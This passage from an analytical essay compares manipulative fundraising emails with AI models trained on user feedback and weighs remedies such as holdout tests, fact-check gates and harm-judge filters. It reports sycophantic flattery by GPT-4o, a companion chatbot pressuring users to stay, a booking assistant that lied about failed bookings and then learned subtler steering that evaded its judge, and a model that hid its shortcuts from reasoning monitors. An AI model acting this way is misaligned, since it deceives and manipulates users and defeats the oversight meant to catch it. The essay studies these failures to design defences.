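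A campaign could use this method without collecting any donations. It could show a few hundred supporters two versions of an email about a matching donor, ask which would make them give, then reveal whether the donor exists and ask again. It wouldn't need a simulation, because it already knows whether the donor exists. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and a campaign willing to invent a donor has little reason to run one.

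El and Zou could add a similar step to *Moloch's Bargain* by showing their simulated customers the original product description after they choose, then letting them choose again. If the customers then rejected pitches with invented features, training on the second choice should reduce misrepresentation.

Using ratings given in hindsight to discourage deception depends on people minding being misled. Some Trump donors stayed loyal after unwanted charges, and some ChatGPT users preferred GPT-4o after its flattery was widely known. If those users knew exactly what they were getting, their choice isn't necessarily a mistake, but a system trained on their later ratings could still learn to flatter them.

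### Asking people what they want

Clicks, purchases and return visits are often called revealed preferences, because they show what people do. Stated preferences are what people say they want. The two can differ when a message provokes a reaction the person would rather not have.

The experiment with companion chatbots shows how time spent and people's stated intentions can conflict. The reply in which the chatbot grabbed a departing user's arm kept people chatting longer, but people were also much more likely to say it would make them quit the app. A company would reward that reply if it trained on time spent and penalize it if it trained on stated intentions. The "one more thing" reply would do well on both measures, so asking people what they intend to do doesn't catch every manipulative reply.

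Ranking posts by stated preferences also made feeds less angry in the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues.

Asking recipients helps much less with false claims, because a donor who believes in a nonexistent donation match may sincerely say the email was useful. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings were also a simple form of stated preference, and they helped produce the flattering GPT-4o update. A better approach would be to ask people later about something they can judge, such as whether the advice worked or whether they still want to receive such emails.

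Surveys also bring back the problem of averaging people's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a group in which 60% want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications. A model trained on the combined preferences will favor directness and serve the minority badly.

Gârbacea proposes learning each user's preferences separately, within safety limits that apply to everyone. This would help when people merely differ in taste, but a model that learns each person's preferences can also learn who responds to manipulation, as the experiment by Williams and colleagues showed. Gârbacea acknowledges this risk and considers it manageable, but the safety limits would have to protect the few people the model could most easily exploit.

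A campaign has less opportunity for this kind of targeting when it sends the same email to its whole list. A simpler way to use stated preferences would be to ask subscribers how often they want to hear from the campaign. That would limit pressure, but subscribers still wouldn't know whether a deadline in an email was real.

### Keeping a holdout group

A holdout group can reveal effects that take months to appear and that people may not be able to report. A campaign would choose some subscribers at random, not send them its most aggressive emails for a year, and then compare their giving with everyone else's.

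Google used a related method on its search ads. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes experiments in which groups of users first saw different ads and then all saw the same ones. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what users had learned earlier. Users who had seen poor ads became less likely to click on later ones, and Google used the findings to cut advertising on its mobile search pages by half.

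The same design would suit fundraising. A campaign could send calm emails to one group and alarming emails to another for six months, then send both groups the same honest appeal. If the second group responded less, the alarming emails had probably reduced its goodwill toward the campaign.

Such a test takes a large list. Suppose 3% of the calmer group would give over a year, compared with 2.7% of the other. By the standard formula for comparing two rates:

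2 × 0.0285 × 0.9715 × 7.84 ÷ 0.003² ≈ 48,000 people per group

A presidential campaign or party committee could easily run a test that large, but it would take nearly the whole list of even a large House campaign. The House campaign might also close before it could use the result. The Danish charity's test, which followed donors for almost two years, was too small, so its estimate of later losses could easily have been due to chance.

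A holdout run by one campaign also doesn't measure harm to other senders. ActBlue could help because it records gifts to thousands of Democratic organizations. If several campaigns each kept a random group of subscribers on honest, less frequent emails, ActBlue could compare how much those subscribers and the others gave to all of these organizations. That would come close to measuring the shared harm that critics of these emails describe.

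AI companies have enough users to run long holdout tests, so they mainly need to decide what to measure. If OpenAI had kept some users on a less flattering model for six months and then compared return visits, users of the flattering model might still have come back more often. A longer test helps only if it measures something that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether users made decisions they later regretted.

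### Checking claims before a message can win

A more direct remedy is to check the facts in emails before comparing their response rates. A campaign could let an email into its A/B test only if someone has seen proof of any donation match or deadline it mentions. The test would then choose the honest version that gets the best response.

A requirement works differently from a penalty. Suppose an honest email raises 6 cents per recipient and one with an invented match raises 6.5 cents. If the campaign subtracts 0.3 cents for a false claim, the false email still wins:

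6.5 − 0.3 = 6.2 cents

If every claim must pass the check first, the false email can't win however much it raises.

Real checks make mistakes, and selection then favors the false claims that get through. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts contain a false claim, and each of those drafts is three times as likely to win as an honest one. Without a check, false drafts win about 43% of the time. Now suppose a checker catches 90% of the false drafts and wrongly blocks 5% of the honest ones, leaving 2 false drafts and 76 honest ones:

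(2 × 3) ÷ (2 × 3 + 76) ≈ 7%

That is a large improvement, but false drafts make up 2.6% of the remaining drafts and still win more than 2.6% of the time. Over many rounds, writers or models may also learn which kinds of false claim the checker misses.

Several experiments suggest that checking would work for language models. Accuracy improved when Chandna and colleagues gave the scoring model the evidence, and Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated fact-checker that agreed closely with professionals. But they used it to measure accuracy, not to decide which replies could win, so we don't yet know how reliable such a checker would remain when another model trains against it.

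Campaigns can keep their messages honest more easily than chatbots can. A campaign makes only a few claims in each email, and it can look up whether a donor has signed an agreement. A chatbot makes claims about almost everything, many of which no one can check quickly.

The parallel with fundraising emails is strong when a chatbot recommends a product, because someone can check its claims against the product page. For flattery, the parallel is little more than an analogy, because there may be no fact to check, as when ChatGPT told a user that a soggy cereal cafe "has potential".

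Even a perfect fact-checker would pass some misleading emails, because an email can leave out important information or ask a suggestive question without stating anything false. ActBlue's badges can correct some false impressions about who gets the money, but badges can't cover everything an email leaves out.

### Filters that taught subtler manipulation

A developer can use another model to judge whether a whole conversation is harmful, instead of checking individual facts. Williams and colleagues tried this on models they trained with simulated user feedback. They used GPT-4o-mini to screen the conversations and didn't train on any it classified as harmful, even if users had liked them.

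Researchers tested four versions of the veto. The first asked the judge a simple question about harm, and the second gave it a list of principles. The third had the judge score harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. The fourth used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. The vetoes often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly best, and combining their advantages didn't always help.

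The booking assistant shows how a filter can backfire. With the veto, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to travel. Williams and colleagues think this is harder to detect than the lying. A user who arrives at the airport without a ticket will notice the lie, but one who decides to stay home may never learn that the booking system failed.

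The judge missed much of this steering because each conversation looked fairly harmless. In other situations, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones that passed. If the missed examples consistently favored the same behavior, that was enough for training to reinforce it.

The researchers also tried continued safety training, which mixes examples of good and bad answers from existing datasets into the training data. The harmful behavior hardly fell, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But the models did better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have believed the training had worked.

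Penalties worked better in Wei and colleagues' simulated courtroom, where a fixed list of evidence made fabrication easy to define. The booking assistant's steering was harder to penalize because an assistant sometimes has good reason to ask whether a person wants to travel.

Developers can also limit the information a model has about the people who score it. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. With an ordinary user, it may have access to the person's background and earlier conversations. Paid raters can still prefer a convincing wrong answer, but training on their ratings gives the model less chance to single out vulnerable people.

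### Penalties that hide the behavior

A penalty works only on behavior that the person or system applying it can see. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

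ActBlue's 92% drop in matching forms could mislead in the same way. ActBlue can easily find a matching claim when a group sets up a form for it. If strict enforcement led some groups to promise matches only in texts and emails, the number of forms would fall faster than the number of false matches. There is no evidence that this happened on a large scale. The comparison with Google's model is also only an analogy, because a consultant can deliberately evade the rules, whereas training can produce the same result without anyone planning it.

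In both fields, someone other than whoever runs the filter or enforces the rules should check the results using a different method. ActBlue could join its senders' mailing lists and compare the donation matches they promise with the documents they provide. A chatbot developer could sample conversations from the situations used in training and look up what really happened, including whether a booking failed before the chatbot advised the user to stay home.
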